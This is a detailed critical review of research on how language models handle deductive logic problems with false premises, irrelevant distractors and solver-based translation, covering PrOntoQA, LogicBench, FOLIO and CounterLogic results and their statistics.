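McGinness and Baumgartner concluded from the 2024 results that progress in reasoning had stalled. No model from August 2024 did significantly better than GPT-4 except with the two prompts that contained no example or strategy, and they attributed that improvement to automatic chains of thought. These results are weak evidence of a stall, because GPT-4 had left room for an improvement of only one to six points on the other four prompts, and a test of 300 questions can barely detect a gain that small. A harder test might have shown either progress or a stall.

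They suggest that the automatic chains of thought came from training or from hidden system prompts, which are instructions that a company adds before the user's text. The evidence in their appendix favours training, at least for Claude 3 Opus. The appendix reproduces the system prompts that Anthropic had published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Only the Sonnet prompt includes an instruction to work through logic problems step by step, yet Opus still wrote 316 tokens on average in response to a bare question.

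Claude 3.5 Sonnet is missing from the table because in a preliminary comparison it scored lower than Claude 3 Opus, by 3 to 14 points depending on the prompt. This is odd, since Sonnet was the newer model and Anthropic rated it higher on most tasks. However, the comparison was uneven because McGinness and Baumgartner used Sonnet through a chat subscription and Opus through an API.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes seems to have made models less accurate. GPT-4's error rate rose from 17% to 25% and o3's from 3% to 9%. In the first paper, McGinness and Baumgartner dismissed GPT-4's rise as within the uncertainty, which they measured as half the range between the one-hop, two-hop and three-hop scores. But GPT-4's scores differed across hops because it found longer problems harder, so that range doesn't measure random noise. Treating the answers as 300 independent trials puts GPT-4's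 rise at about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not compelling given how many comparisons could be made. The rise for o3 is closer to three standard errors. None of the papers explains these increases.

### Whether right steps went with right answers

The studies also examined the written steps. McGinness and Baumgartner called an answer complete if it contained every fact and rule the proof needs, and faithful if those also appeared in the order the prescribed strategy requires.

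GPT-4 got its best result, 98.7%, with the top-down prompt, which calls for backward chaining, but only 46% of its correct answers followed the top-down order. The share was between 68% and 79% for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and 97% for DeepSeek-R1. Most models followed bottom-up order more consistently, and in the third paper GPT-4 and all the later models did so in at least 94% of their correct answers. This is probably because a model working forwards writes down new facts that it can then use, while a model working backwards has to keep track of which paths have already failed.

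The strategies also used many tokens for the accuracy they gained in 2023. With a single worked example, GPT-4 had a 6% error rate and used 92 tokens per answer. With the strategy prompts, it used between 250 and 371 tokens per answer and had error rates between 1% and 6%.

In their 2024 paper, McGinness and Baumgartner reported that for the models of December 2023, the correlation between showing all the right steps and giving the right answer was below 0.3 in every case and close to zero in half of them. They called this result alarming. Some answers contained a full proof in the right order followed by the wrong verdict. A year later, they found a weak to medium positive correlation for the August 2024 models and took it as a sign of improvement.

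The models may really have improved, but the papers can't establish that because none of them recalculated the 2023 correlations with the later methods. The first paper used spaCy, a language-processing program, to find facts and rules in the models' answers. The second also used spaCy, but added a partly manual check for missing steps. The third concluded that no fully automatic method was reliable, and used 118 hand-made text patterns and a manual review of 835 answers. If spaCy missed steps in the answers, this would have weakened the correlation in the first paper.

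For GPT-4 there is also an arithmetical limit. When nearly all answers are right, few wrong ones remain to correlate with anything. Let c be the share of right answers and s the share of answers in which the program finds all the steps, with s no larger than c. The highest possible correlation is then

√[s(1 − c) / (c(1 − s))].

GPT-4 got about 96% right across the three strategies. If the program had found complete steps in 70% of GPT-4's answers, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.31, even if every wrong answer had a step missing. With complete steps in 95%, the limit would be 0.89. Better detection of steps could therefore raise a low correlation considerably with no change in the model. This limit doesn't explain the low correlation for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, which may well be real because both models made many mistakes.

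Even the first paper contains some contrary evidence. McGinness and Baumgartner also measured recall, the share of the needed facts that appear somewhere in the answer, in any order. In 2023, recall was already higher for right answers than for wrong ones in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. With the magic-set prompt, Gemini Pro's right answers contained 82% of the needed facts on average, compared with 58% for its wrong ones.

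### Leaving the deduction to a solver

McGinness and Baumgartner also tried having the language model only translate the English into a formal notation, while a conventional program does the logic. The program has no world knowledge, so a false premise is no harder for it than a true one, and world knowledge can interfere only during the translation. The program can also search through a few dozen distractors in milliseconds.

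*Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) describes in detail the first version of an approach in which a language model writes a logic program and a separate system runs it. This version was built for the models of December 2023. The models made several kinds of translation error, including reversed rules ("every feline is a sheep" for "every sheep is a feline") and lost or added negations. They also made knowledge errors, in which a model added its own knowledge to the translation, for instance by writing "integer divisible by 2" where the text has "even number".

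To catch such errors, they hand-wrote a second translator for the narrow range of English that PrOntoQA uses, and used a theorem prover to check whether each of the model's rules followed from that translator's version. If a rule didn't follow, the program tried reversing it or changing its negations, and kept a correction that did follow. This works for PrOntoQA because a reliable translator is available. Ordinary text has no such translator, and if it did, the language model's translation would be unnecessary.

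The 2025 version is simpler and uses Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Z3 can prove a conclusion by showing that its opposite contradicts the premises. In the problem above, adding "Alex is not luminous" to the premises produces a contradiction, so Alex must be luminous.

In two of the three versions of the experiment, Z3 ran twice on each problem, once with the statement in question and once with its opposite. Exactly one of the two should be consistent with the premises. If both are, the translation has probably lost a rule, and if neither is, the translated premises contradict each other. In either case, the language model got a second prompt to repair its work. The check misses translation errors that still leave exactly one consistent option. If the model drops the "not" from the one rule that decides the question, for example, Z3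 will return the wrong answer without triggering the second prompt.

For the translation McGinness and Baumgartner used three small open models that run on a single consumer graphics card.

| Model | Three examples | Three examples and repair | One example and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 99.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Falcon 3 (10 billion) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

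These scores match those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest that even small models can copy a false premise such as "every feline is a snake" without correcting it. The study didn't test the same three models without Z3, so it can't show how much of the success is due to the solver.

The amount of computation is easier to compare. A language model with N active parameters needs roughly 2Nn arithmetic operations to process n tokens, counting both prompt and answer. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and averaged 1,928 tokens per problem with the plainest prompt, so it needed about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per problem. Phi-4 with one example needed 2 × 14 billion × 1,281, or 3.6 × 10¹³, about a quarter as many. Gemma and Falcon needed fewer still. Running Z3 added a negligible amount of computation.

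Near-perfect scores may mean that the models had seen the problems in training. PrOntoQA reduces this risk by generating new problems on demand, but its vocabulary is fixed, and by 2025 frontier models could describe the benchmark when asked. McGinness and Baumgartner therefore replaced all its concepts, properties and personal names with new ones ("animal" became "angel", for example) and reran some of the tests. Phi-4 went from 100% to 99.3% and Gemma stayed at 100%. Falcon fell from 99.7% to 93%, so it had probably benefited from the familiar vocabulary.

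Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse with the new words, scoring between 99.3% and 100% on the four prompts that were repeated. Its score for the bare question with the original words is 89.7% in the contamination check but 98.7% in the main results, a difference that two swapped digits would explain. Neither score is evidence of contamination, since a model that had memorised the old vocabulary should have done better with it than with the new one. The check can't rule out that the model was trained on the same kind of problem with other words, because the sentence patterns and proof structure stayed the same.

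### How hard the "hardest" setting is

McGinness and Baumgartner describe false ontologies with distractors as the hardest conditions in PrOntoQA and say that the original paper did not test them. The second claim is wrong as stated. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Saparov and He say they added a distractor to their problems to prevent word matching, and they make no exception for false ontologies. They also tested false ontologies at up to five hops. Their problems did not include side branches that apply to the individual in question. McGinness and Baumgartner elsewhere call these "relevant distractors", which is a better name for what was new.

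The claim that this setting is the hardest is based on the pilot, where it produced the lowest scores. But the pilot did not test fictional ontologies with distractors, and in 2022 false ontologies had been only slightly harder than fictional ones. It also did not test problems with distractors and more than three hops. GPT-4's accuracy was falling by about ten points per hop at that limit, so problems with four or five hops would almost certainly have been harder for it.

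Some results suggest that this setting is harder than ordinary PrOntoQA, even for newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly all the PrOntoQA problems in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, but in this setting GPT-4o scored between 93% and 95%, and DeepSeek-R1 between 92% and 97%. The prompts also differed, so the false premises and extra distractors may not explain the whole gap.

The scoring is lenient in one respect. Every problem has an answer that follows from the premises, so "cannot be determined" is always a mistake, but McGinness and Baumgartner counted unclear answers and refusals as "false", which is right half the time. If a model gives no clear answer to a share r of the problems and gets a share a of the rest right, its expected score is

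(1 − r)a + r/2.

Half credit for unclear answers hardly matters for the best models, since a score of 98.7% leaves room for at most 2.6% of unclear answers. It matters more at the bottom of the table, because a model would score about 50% by guessing, by always answering "false" or by declining every question, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these. The third paper also reports a manual check of wrong answers, in case a correct answer had been misread, but no check of right ones, so any corrections could only raise a score.

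These problems also contain the subtler cue from the 2022 problems, a distractor concept that appears only once: the problem about Alex mentions dogs in a single sentence. GPT-4 probably wasn't using this cue when it answered in a single word, since its accuracy fell by 23 points between one hop and three. Models that score close to 100% at every length show no such drop, so the evidence that they follow the chain has to come from their written steps. These steps were complete in at least 99% of the correct answers from each of the three June 2025 models.

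The setting requires little search. The problem about Alex needs a lookahead of two steps, far fewer than the number at which DeepSeek-R1 and o3 began to fail in the tests by Rameshkumar and colleagues.

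## Irrelevant and counterfactual statements crossed in one experiment

McGinness and Baumgartner never tested distractors without false premises, so their results can't show how much of GPT-4's drop each change caused. Separating the two effects requires four conditions: neither change, distractors only, false premises only, and both together. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) tested seven models under all four in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*.

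### The questions and the two changes

The questions come from *LogicBench* (2024), a set of short everyday stories that each require a single rule of inference. Hoppe and colleagues used the part with "every" and "some" statements, which has 520 yes-or-no questions about 180 stories. It covers nine rules, including modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism (from "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q).

In one worked example from the prompts, the premises are that a person who leaves late will miss their train and that James left late. The question is whether these premises entail that James will not miss his train, and the answer is no.

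To add noise, Hoppe and colleagues put between one and four irrelevant sentences before the story. They used three kinds:

- **Encyclopedic** sentences come from the opening summaries of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. "The Danube is a river in Europe" would be a simple case.
- **Logical** sentences come from FOLIO, another reasoning benchmark, which contains premises such as "All paper is woodware".
- **Tautological** sentences are true whatever the world is like. There are 22, all written by hand, including "True is not false".

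None of this noise, such as the statements about paper or the Danube, applies to James, whereas most of the distractors in McGinness and Baumgartner's problems applied to Alex and allowed a side chain of reasoning. The noise here tests whether a system can ignore unrelated text, which is easier than choosing among several rules that all apply.

Hoppe and colleagues made a rule counterfactual by inserting a single "not". The rule about trains becomes "if a person leaves late, they will not miss their train", so James will not miss his, and the answer to the same question changes from no to yes. They made this change to eight of the nine rules, which gave them 160 questions.

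Each model answered in three ways: directly, with a chain of thought, and by autoformalisation, which means translating the problem into logic for a separate program to solve. McGinness and Baumgartner used Z3 as the solver. Hoppe and colleagues used a theorem prover called Vampire and substituted a random yes or no when it couldn't read the formulas.

The prompts for direct and chain-of-thought answers included a warning that some of the text might not be relevant, and two of the three worked examples contained an irrelevant sentence. The prompts gave the models no such help with false premises.

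### Results for seven models

The models were GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1. The table gives their average accuracy with a chain of thought, in percent.

| Premises | No noise | Encyclopedic | Logical | Tautological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 74 | 73 | 74 |
| Counterfactual | 62 | 58 | 62 | 65 |

On the original premises, noise barely changed the accuracy of direct answers, which stayed at 73% to 74%. Autoformalisation started at about the same level but lost 4 to 11 points, depending on the kind of noise.

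The inserted "not" lowered every method's average score by about 12 or 13 points. GPT-4o-mini had the best average of the seven models, but with a chain of thought it scored only 63% to 68% on the counterfactual questions, where guessing gives 50%.

### Why noise damages a translation

Irrelevant sentences did the most harm to the method that used a theorem prover. This is surprising because a prover can ignore a premise it doesn't need, but the language model first has to translate the sentence into a formula, and a malformed formula can make the whole input unreadable to the prover.

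Most of the damage came about in this way. If the prover can read a share e of the translations and gets a share v of those right, and a coin decides the rest, accuracy is

ev + (1 − e)/2.

With logical noise, the share of GPT-4o-mini's translations that the prover could read fell from 98% to 74%, and 80% of the readable ones led to correct answers. With coin flips for the rest, the expected accuracy is 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.5, or 72%. The measured accuracy was 73%, compared with 84% without noise. For the smaller Gemma model, the prover could read 41% of translations without noise and 4% with logical noise, so nearly all of its answers with logical noise were coin flips.

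Encyclopedic sentences did the least harm. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models left these out as unsuitable for translation, whereas sentences that already looked like logic prompted them to write formulas. Tautologies led the models to write "true" and "false" as symbols, which the notation didn't define.

The number of noise sentences mattered only for the logical kind. In tests of the two models that translated best, each additional logical sentence lowered accuracy, probably because each could require a new type of formula. The first tautology lowered accuracy, but adding more did not lower it further.

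McGinness and Baumgartner's pipeline with the Z3 solver scored close to 100% despite the many distractors in the problems. However, the distractors used the same few sentence patterns as the rest of the problem, so a model that could translate the other sentences could also translate the distractors.

Hoppe and colleagues also had the model repair failed translations up to three times, giving it either a general error notice or a message that identified the fault. This fixed the syntax but did not make the answers more accurate. With encyclopedic noise and specific messages, the larger Llama model's share of readable translations rose from 78% to 97%, but its accuracy went from 72% to 70%. If the repaired translations had been as reliable as the others, which were right 80% of the time, accuracy would have reached about 79%. Many of the repaired formulas must therefore have mistranslated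 the story, even though they were grammatical.

Another version added warnings about likely mistakes in meaning, such as a question that mentions something absent from the translated story. GPT-4o-mini triggered 161 warnings on the unchanged questions and fixed 54 on the first attempt. These warnings did not consistently improve accuracy either.

### Whether the two changes make each other worse

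The lowest score in the table, 58%, is for counterfactual premises with encyclopedic noise, but that alone doesn't mean that noise and false premises reinforce each other. Two harmful changes should do more harm together than either does alone. The question is whether they do more than the sum of their separate effects, which statisticians call an interaction and measure as a difference of differences. Write A for accuracy, with one subscript for noise and one for counterfactual premises, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

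I = (A₁₁ − A₀₁) − (A₁₀ − A₀₀).

The first bracket is the effect of noise on counterfactual questions and the second is its effect on the original ones. If I is zero, the losses from noise and from counterfactual statements add up, and if it is negative, the combined loss is greater than their sum.

For a chain of thought with encyclopedic noise, I = (58 − 62) − (74 − 74) = −4 points. It is +1 for logical noise and +3 for tautological noise, so the three values average zero.

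Under logical noise, I has opposite signs for the other two methods. Direct answers averaged 73% on the original premises and 56% on the counterfactual ones, a loss of 17 points compared with 12 or 13 without noise, so I is about −4 or −5. Autoformalisation fell seven points, from 61% to 54%, so I is about +5 or +6.

The positive figure for autoformalisation is mostly an effect of the scale, because a method at 61% cannot lose 12 points without falling below chance, which is 50%. Autoformalisation scored about 22 points above chance with neither change, 11 with logical noise and 10 with counterfactual premises. Logical noise therefore halved the margin. If it also halved the 10-point margin with counterfactual premises, five points would remain. The actual margin with both changes was four, so the two changes hardly interact in proportional terms.

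The figures for direct and chain-of-thought answers are small compared with the uncertainty. For one model with an accuracy of 62% on 160 questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 160) = 0.075,

or 7.5 points either way. On the 520 original questions it is about four points. An interaction combines four such scores, and if they were independent its margin for a single model would be about 12 points. Averaging seven models would bring this down to about 4.5 if their errors were unrelated, but the models answered the same questions and probably stumbled on some of the same ones. On the other hand, comparing the same questions with and without noise removes some of the error.

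An interaction of four or five points could therefore easily be due to chance. The best hint of a real interaction is that encyclopedic noise lowered the chain-of-thought score on counterfactual questions for all seven models, by three to five points each, but had no consistent effect on the original questions. However, tautological noise raised the counterfactual score for six of the seven models, and there is no obvious reason why a statement like "True is not false" would help a model answer those questions.

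A chain of thought made the most difference when both changes were present. With logical noise, it added nothing on the original premises and six points on the counterfactual ones. Writing out the steps may help a model keep track of an unexpected premise when other text surrounds it, although a six-point gain for a single model could again be due to chance.

### What the inserted "not" changes

The loss of 12 or 13 points is too large to be chance, but it isn't clear that false premises caused it. Inserting "not" makes a premise conflict with expectation, but it also adds a negation and reverses the answer. A model will give the old answer, which is now wrong, if it misses the "not" or if it processes the word but relies on prior knowledge instead, and the score is the same in both cases.

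Overlooking the word would not have to happen often. Suppose a model is right 74% of the time when it reads the premise correctly, and overlooks the "not" in a share k of the questions. Its accuracy is then

0.74(1 − k) + 0.26k = 0.74 − 0.48k,

which comes to 62% when k is one quarter. Missing one inserted "not" in four would explain the whole drop without any influence from world knowledge. *LogicBench* had already found that language models have trouble with rules involving negation, even in problems that need only one rule.

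The balance of answers changed too. In the original set, 340 of the 520 answers are "no", or 65%, while Hoppe and colleagues balanced the counterfactual set between yes and no. A system that always said "no" would fall from 65% to 50%, a larger drop than the one they measured, without having read a single premise. No model was that crude, but a model that got 90% of the "no" questions right and 50% of the "yes" questions would still lose about six points from the change in balance. (The interaction is less exposed to this problem, since it compares noise and no noise within each set.)

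The autoformalisation results give a reason to suspect the negation itself. With Vampire, as with Z3, a false premise can cause errors only during translation. Vampire could parse the counterfactual translations about as often as the originals, or more often, but accuracy dropped, so more of the translations must have had the wrong meaning. Hoppe and colleagues infer that the models often mistranslated the added "not". The drop also varied with the notation, and GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points in standard logical notation but 12 in TPTP, a format made for theorem provers.

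A control would be to insert a "not" that makes a premise more believable. For example, "If a person leaves late, they will catch their train" would become "If a person leaves late, they will not catch their train". This adds the same word and reverses the answer in the same way, but it doesn't conflict with common sense. If accuracy fell just as far, the negation would be the cause.

In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) took the opposite approach, keeping the conflict but leaving out the negation. They used 81 FOLIO problems in which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had replaced key nouns by hand with implausible ones. The swap adds no "not" and doesn't change the right answer (true, false or uncertain). The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the swap.

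| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Translation and prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85 → 44 | 88 → 62 | 60 → 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 → 48 | 93 → 73 | 60 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 65 | 88 → 86 | 67 → 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 69 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 → 81 | 89 → 90 | 70 → 74 |

Direct-answer scores fell by 11 to 41 points, so implausible content can lower scores substantially even without negation. About a fifth of Qwen2.5 7B's answers changed from "true" to "false", as expected if the model rejects conclusions because they sound wrong.

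These models may have lost their advantage when the nouns changed because common knowledge gives the right answer to many of the 81 original problems. Memorisation is a less likely explanation. FOLIO had been public since 2022, but the models' direct answers were right on only 33% to 66% of its full validation set of 204 problems, so they can't have memorised much of it.

Accuracy for translation with a prover changed by no more than five points, and none of the changes was statistically significant, although 81 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect. The same general method lost 12 or 13 points in the LogicBench experiment. The two studies used different models and problems, but the difference in results fits the suspicion that the LogicBench loss came from the added "not" and the changed balance of answers. Direct answers lost accuracy in both studies, and world knowledge remains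 a good explanation for at least part of that loss.

The prover's results were stable, but their accuracy was low. In most cases a chain of thought did better even on the altered problems, because translations fail for reasons unrelated to belief. If a model writes one premise about "Dog" and another about "CuteDog", for example, the prover cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog, and returns "uncertain". In preliminary tests by Bansal and colleagues, as in the LogicBench study, sending error messages back to the model produced more readable formulas but fewer right answers.

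A later competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11, is designed to avoid the reversed answer. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, the organisers sort arguments into four groups by validity and plausibility, and compare plausible with implausible arguments while keeping validity balanced. In two of the four subtasks, the model must also identify the premises that a conclusion depends on.

### Doubtful labels and small models

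Three people who answered LogicBench questions averaged about 90%. Some of the 10% shortfall may be human error, but people can also reasonably disagree about what follows from an everyday story, so even a perfect reasoner might not score 100%. Such doubtful labels lower scores in every condition. They would explain the counterfactual loss only if the altered questions had more of them.

Hoppe and colleagues list an altered rule for disjunctive syllogism that derives Q from "P or not Q" and "not P", but the correct conclusion is "not Q". This may be only a misprint. If they labelled the questions by that rule, however, and the 160 questions are spread evenly over the eight rules, 20 of them have the wrong answer, and a model that reasoned perfectly would score 87.5%.

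A solver can check labels if the problems exist as formulas as well as text. LLMEval used the solver Z3 to verify the answers in one part of LLMEval-Logic, a Chinese benchmark. This removes errors in the logic, but someone still has to check that each formula matches the meaning of its text.

All seven models in the LogicBench study date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap version of GPT-4o, and Hoppe and colleagues ran the other six in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy somewhat. Later results suggest that false premises do less harm to better models that write out their steps. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B still lost 20 points or more when using a chain of thought, but the other three models lost less than three points or improved slightly. The reasoning models of June 2025 made few mistakes on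 McGinness and Baumgartner's false ontologies, even with distractors that applied to the individual in question.

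## CounterLogic: the same argument forms with and without a knowledge conflict

Hoppe and colleagues made premises false by inserting a "not", which also reversed the right answer. A cleaner comparison would keep the argument form and the answer fixed and change only whether the statements agree with the world. *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025) introduces CounterLogic, a benchmark built for this purpose. It has 1,800 yes-or-no problems, 200 in each of nine argument forms. Half the arguments in each form are valid, and half agree with common knowledge.

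### Building an item

CounterLogic builds its sentences from ten triples of nested categories, such as siameses, cats and felines, or sedans, cars and vehicles. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) had used such triples to write syllogisms. Each CounterLogic sentence relates two categories with "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". The natural order can give the true sentence "all siameses are cats", and the inverted order the false sentence "all cats are siameses". Each sentence also has an exact negation, which for "all cats are siameses" is "some cats are not siameses".

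These sentences then replace the letters in an argument form. The nine forms include modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", two of the others are:

- modus tollens: p → q, ¬q ⊢ ¬p
- destructive dilemma: p → q, r → s, ¬q ∨ ¬s ⊢ ¬p ∨ ¬r

The researchers made invalid arguments by replacing the statements in the conclusion with unrelated ones. GPT-4o then rewrote each argument as a short text and a question.

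The following pair uses modus tollens, with the wording slightly simplified.

| | Conflicting version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | If all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. | If all vehicles are cars, then all aircraft are planes. |
| Second premise | Some aircraft are not planes. | Some aircraft are not planes. |
| Question | Are there any cars that aren't vehicles? | Are there any vehicles that aren't cars? |
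| Answer from the premises | yes | yes |
| Answer from common knowledge | no | yes |

In both versions the second premise denies that all aircraft are planes, so the "if" part of the first premise must be false too. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered "no" to the conflicting version and "yes" to the aligned one. Its written steps make the right answer less impressive. On the aligned version it first called the inference a fallacy and wrote that nothing followed, then concluded that not all vehicles are cars. It may have got there from what it knew about vehicles. (The researchers label the two versions the other way round, but the false conclusion is the one about cars.)

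The wording of the questions is a weakness. GPT-4o was instructed to leave out phrases like "in this context", so "Are there any cars that aren't vehicles?" looks like a question about real cars. The only sign that it isn't is the general instruction to judge by the premises, whether or not they are true. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be correct about the real world.

### Eleven models on six datasets

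The researchers tested 11 models with a chain of thought on CounterLogic and five other datasets: LogicBench, FOLIO, Hierarchical Syllogisms and two KNOT datasets. Hierarchical Syllogisms adapts the earlier syllogisms about siameses and cats. The KNOT datasets contain passages that contradict known facts and questions to answer from those passages.

The table below averages the revised paper's results over the 11 models. It covers only valid arguments. Figures are percentages or percentage points, and gaps were calculated before rounding. The last column concerns Flag and Reason, a remedy described later.

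| Dataset | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap | Gap for the two reasoning models | Gap with Flag and Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Syllogisms | 96 | 68 | 27 | under 1 | 11 |
| LogicBench | 82 | 64 | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| FOLIO | 88 | 73 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit | 32 | 19 | 13 | 21 | 12 |
| CounterLogic | 76 | 71 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| KNOT, explicit | 59 | 55 | 4 | −5 | 5 |
| Average | 72 | 58 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

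The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reported a headline gap of 27 points (96% versus 69%), compared with 14 in the revision. The earlier percentages closely match those for Hierarchical Syllogisms alone, which has the largest gap of any dataset, so the earlier gap seems to be for that dataset.

The 14-point figure averages results from datasets that were labeled in different ways. Only CounterLogic and Hierarchical Syllogisms came with labels for agreement with common knowledge. For the other four datasets, the researchers asked the models whether each conclusion was factually true and sorted the problems by the models' answers. In KNOT, this left about one aligned problem for every 15 conflicting ones, so its aligned scores are based on few problems.

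The two reasoning models were o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Across the six datasets they averaged 75% on aligned problems and 67% on conflicting ones. The other nine models had an average gap of 15 points. The two groups differed most on Hierarchical Syllogisms, where o3-mini scored 89.7% on both kinds of problem and the DeepSeek-trained Llama scored 98.6% on aligned problems and 97.6% on conflicting ones, while the other nine lost 33 points on average. But on FOLIO both reasoning models lost about 15 points, as much as the other nine. Some newer models have almost no gap on syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% when logic and belief agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted.

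The gap could mean that true conclusions help, that false ones hurt, or both. To check, Balappanawar and colleagues replaced the nouns in the syllogisms with random strings such as "nsjf". Accuracy was between the aligned and conflicting scores, so both seem to happen. GPT-3.5 showed the same order on true, fictional and false ontologies.

### Argument form and depth

CounterLogic's average gap is one of the smallest in the table, but the gap varies widely by argument form. It was about 32 points for disjunctive syllogism and above 30 for destructive dilemma.

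Every form has the same number of items, so these two results constrain the rest. If the nine gaps average g and two of them come to about 62 points together, the other seven average

(9g − 62) / 7.

With g = 4.3, the figure behind the table, the average gap across the other seven forms is about −3 points. With g = 6, roughly the gap the researchers report for the shortest arguments in a separate test of depth, it is about −1. So a conflict with common knowledge did no harm on average outside the two forms. Each form has only about 50 valid items of each kind, so the gap for a single form could be off by as much as 18 points. An error that large would not explain a gap of 30 points, but it makes comparisons among the other seven forms unreliable.

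Disjunctive syllogism and destructive dilemma both involve negation, and the models scored lower on forms with negation (74%) than on forms without it (84%). Negation alone can't explain the gap between the aligned and conflicting versions, because both contain it. But it may make the deduction hard enough that a model relies on prior knowledge instead.

The researchers lengthened the arguments by replacing p → q with p → x₁ → q, then adding x₂ and so on. The gap did not widen, as it should have if any kind of difficulty could cause it. In the blog post *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals*, Kumaraguru (2026), one of the researchers, takes this to mean that the trouble lies in the first moment of conflict, not in the length of the chain.

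However, the statements added to lengthen the arguments were always true, so longer arguments had more steps but hardly more conflict. The test therefore shows only that length by itself did not matter. CounterLogic does not test anything like McGinness and Baumgartner's false ontologies, in which sheep are felines and felines are snakes, and nearly every hop adds a new false premise.

### Flag and Reason

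The remedy uses two prompts in one conversation. The first gives the model only the conclusion and asks whether it is factually correct, yes or no. The second gives the whole argument and asks whether the conclusion follows. In Kumaraguru's example, the argument is that all pigs are animals and all animals are birds, so all pigs are birds. The model first answers that pigs are not birds, then judges the argument.

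The researchers report that Flag and Reason cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised accuracy by 4 points, but their detailed results give a gap of about 8 points and a gain of just over 3. The benefit disappeared when they put both questions into a single prompt.

Almost all of the narrowing came from Hierarchical Syllogisms and LogicBench, and the gap on FOLIO did not change. On LogicBench, the gap narrowed partly because scores on aligned problems fell from 82% to 78%. Llama 3.1 8B is the extreme case. Its score on conflicting LogicBench problems rose from 58% to 88%, but its score on aligned ones fell from 63% to 43%, which looks more like a new bias in the opposite direction than the removal of the old one.

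### Is the fault in belief or in logic?

CounterLogic attributes the gap to a failure of belief inhibition, the ability to set aside what one knows when a task requires it. On this hypothesis, the models can do the logic, but their knowledge of the world interferes. The main evidence is that Flag and Reason helps even though it teaches no logic. Psychologists explain belief bias in people similarly.

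The chains of thought provide a second piece of evidence. The researchers sorted the models' sentences by function and estimated each sentence's importance by removing it, letting the model continue, and checking whether later sentences still appeared. In ordinary reasoning, sentences that retrieved facts or expressed uncertainty were among the most important. With Flag and Reason, sentences that made deductions mattered more. The researchers take this to mean that the model was no longer distracted by its own knowledge. But their "fact retrieval" category includes recalling details of the problem, and in the worked example about cars and vehicles, sentences in that category mostly restate or interpret the premises. A high score for fact retrieval is therefore poor evidence that the model was using its knowledge of the world.

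They also had models write evidence for or against a conclusion, then added it to the problem. Such evidence bears on whether the conclusion is true but not on whether it follows from the premises, so it works as a distractor. On valid arguments, accuracy rose with supporting evidence and fell with opposing evidence, even though the prompt warned that the evidence might be made up. This result is good evidence that belief affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the models' underlying reasoning is sound.

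The headline comparison can't show this either, because it uses only valid arguments, for which the right answer is "yes". A model that tended to answer "no" whenever a conclusion sounded false would produce the same gap, however well it reasoned. Separating that tendency from reasoning ability requires invalid arguments, for which "no" is the right answer.

Hierarchical Syllogisms apparently contains no invalid arguments. In the 2024 study that supplied its material, only valid forms had unbelievable conclusions. In the CounterLogic results, each model's overall score on this dataset is also the average of its two scores on valid arguments, with no contribution from invalid ones. If so, a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%, and any prompt that made models say "yes" more often would have seemed to improve their reasoning. This dataset has the largest gap and the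 largest accuracy gain from Flag and Reason.

CounterLogic does have invalid items, and half its items are valid, so the accuracy on invalid ones follows from the other figures. The models averaged 82.6% overall and 73.5% on valid items, which gives

2 × 82.6 − 73.5 = 91.7% on invalid items.

The models wrongly rejected about a quarter of the valid arguments but wrongly accepted about 8% of the invalid ones. With Flag and Reason, accuracy rose to 79% on valid arguments but fell to 88% on invalid ones, for a net gain of one point.

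Psychologists have a standard way to separate a change in skill from a change in readiness to say "yes". If H is the share of valid arguments that a model accepts, F the share of invalid ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model tells the two apart. For the average shares, d′ is about 2.0 without Flag and Reason and 2.0 with it. So on CounterLogic the remedy seems to have made models readier to accept arguments without making them better judges of validity. This is a rough calculation, because it pools 11 different models. The invalid items are also a weak test: their conclusions contain statements unrelated to the premises, so a model could reject many of them by matching words.

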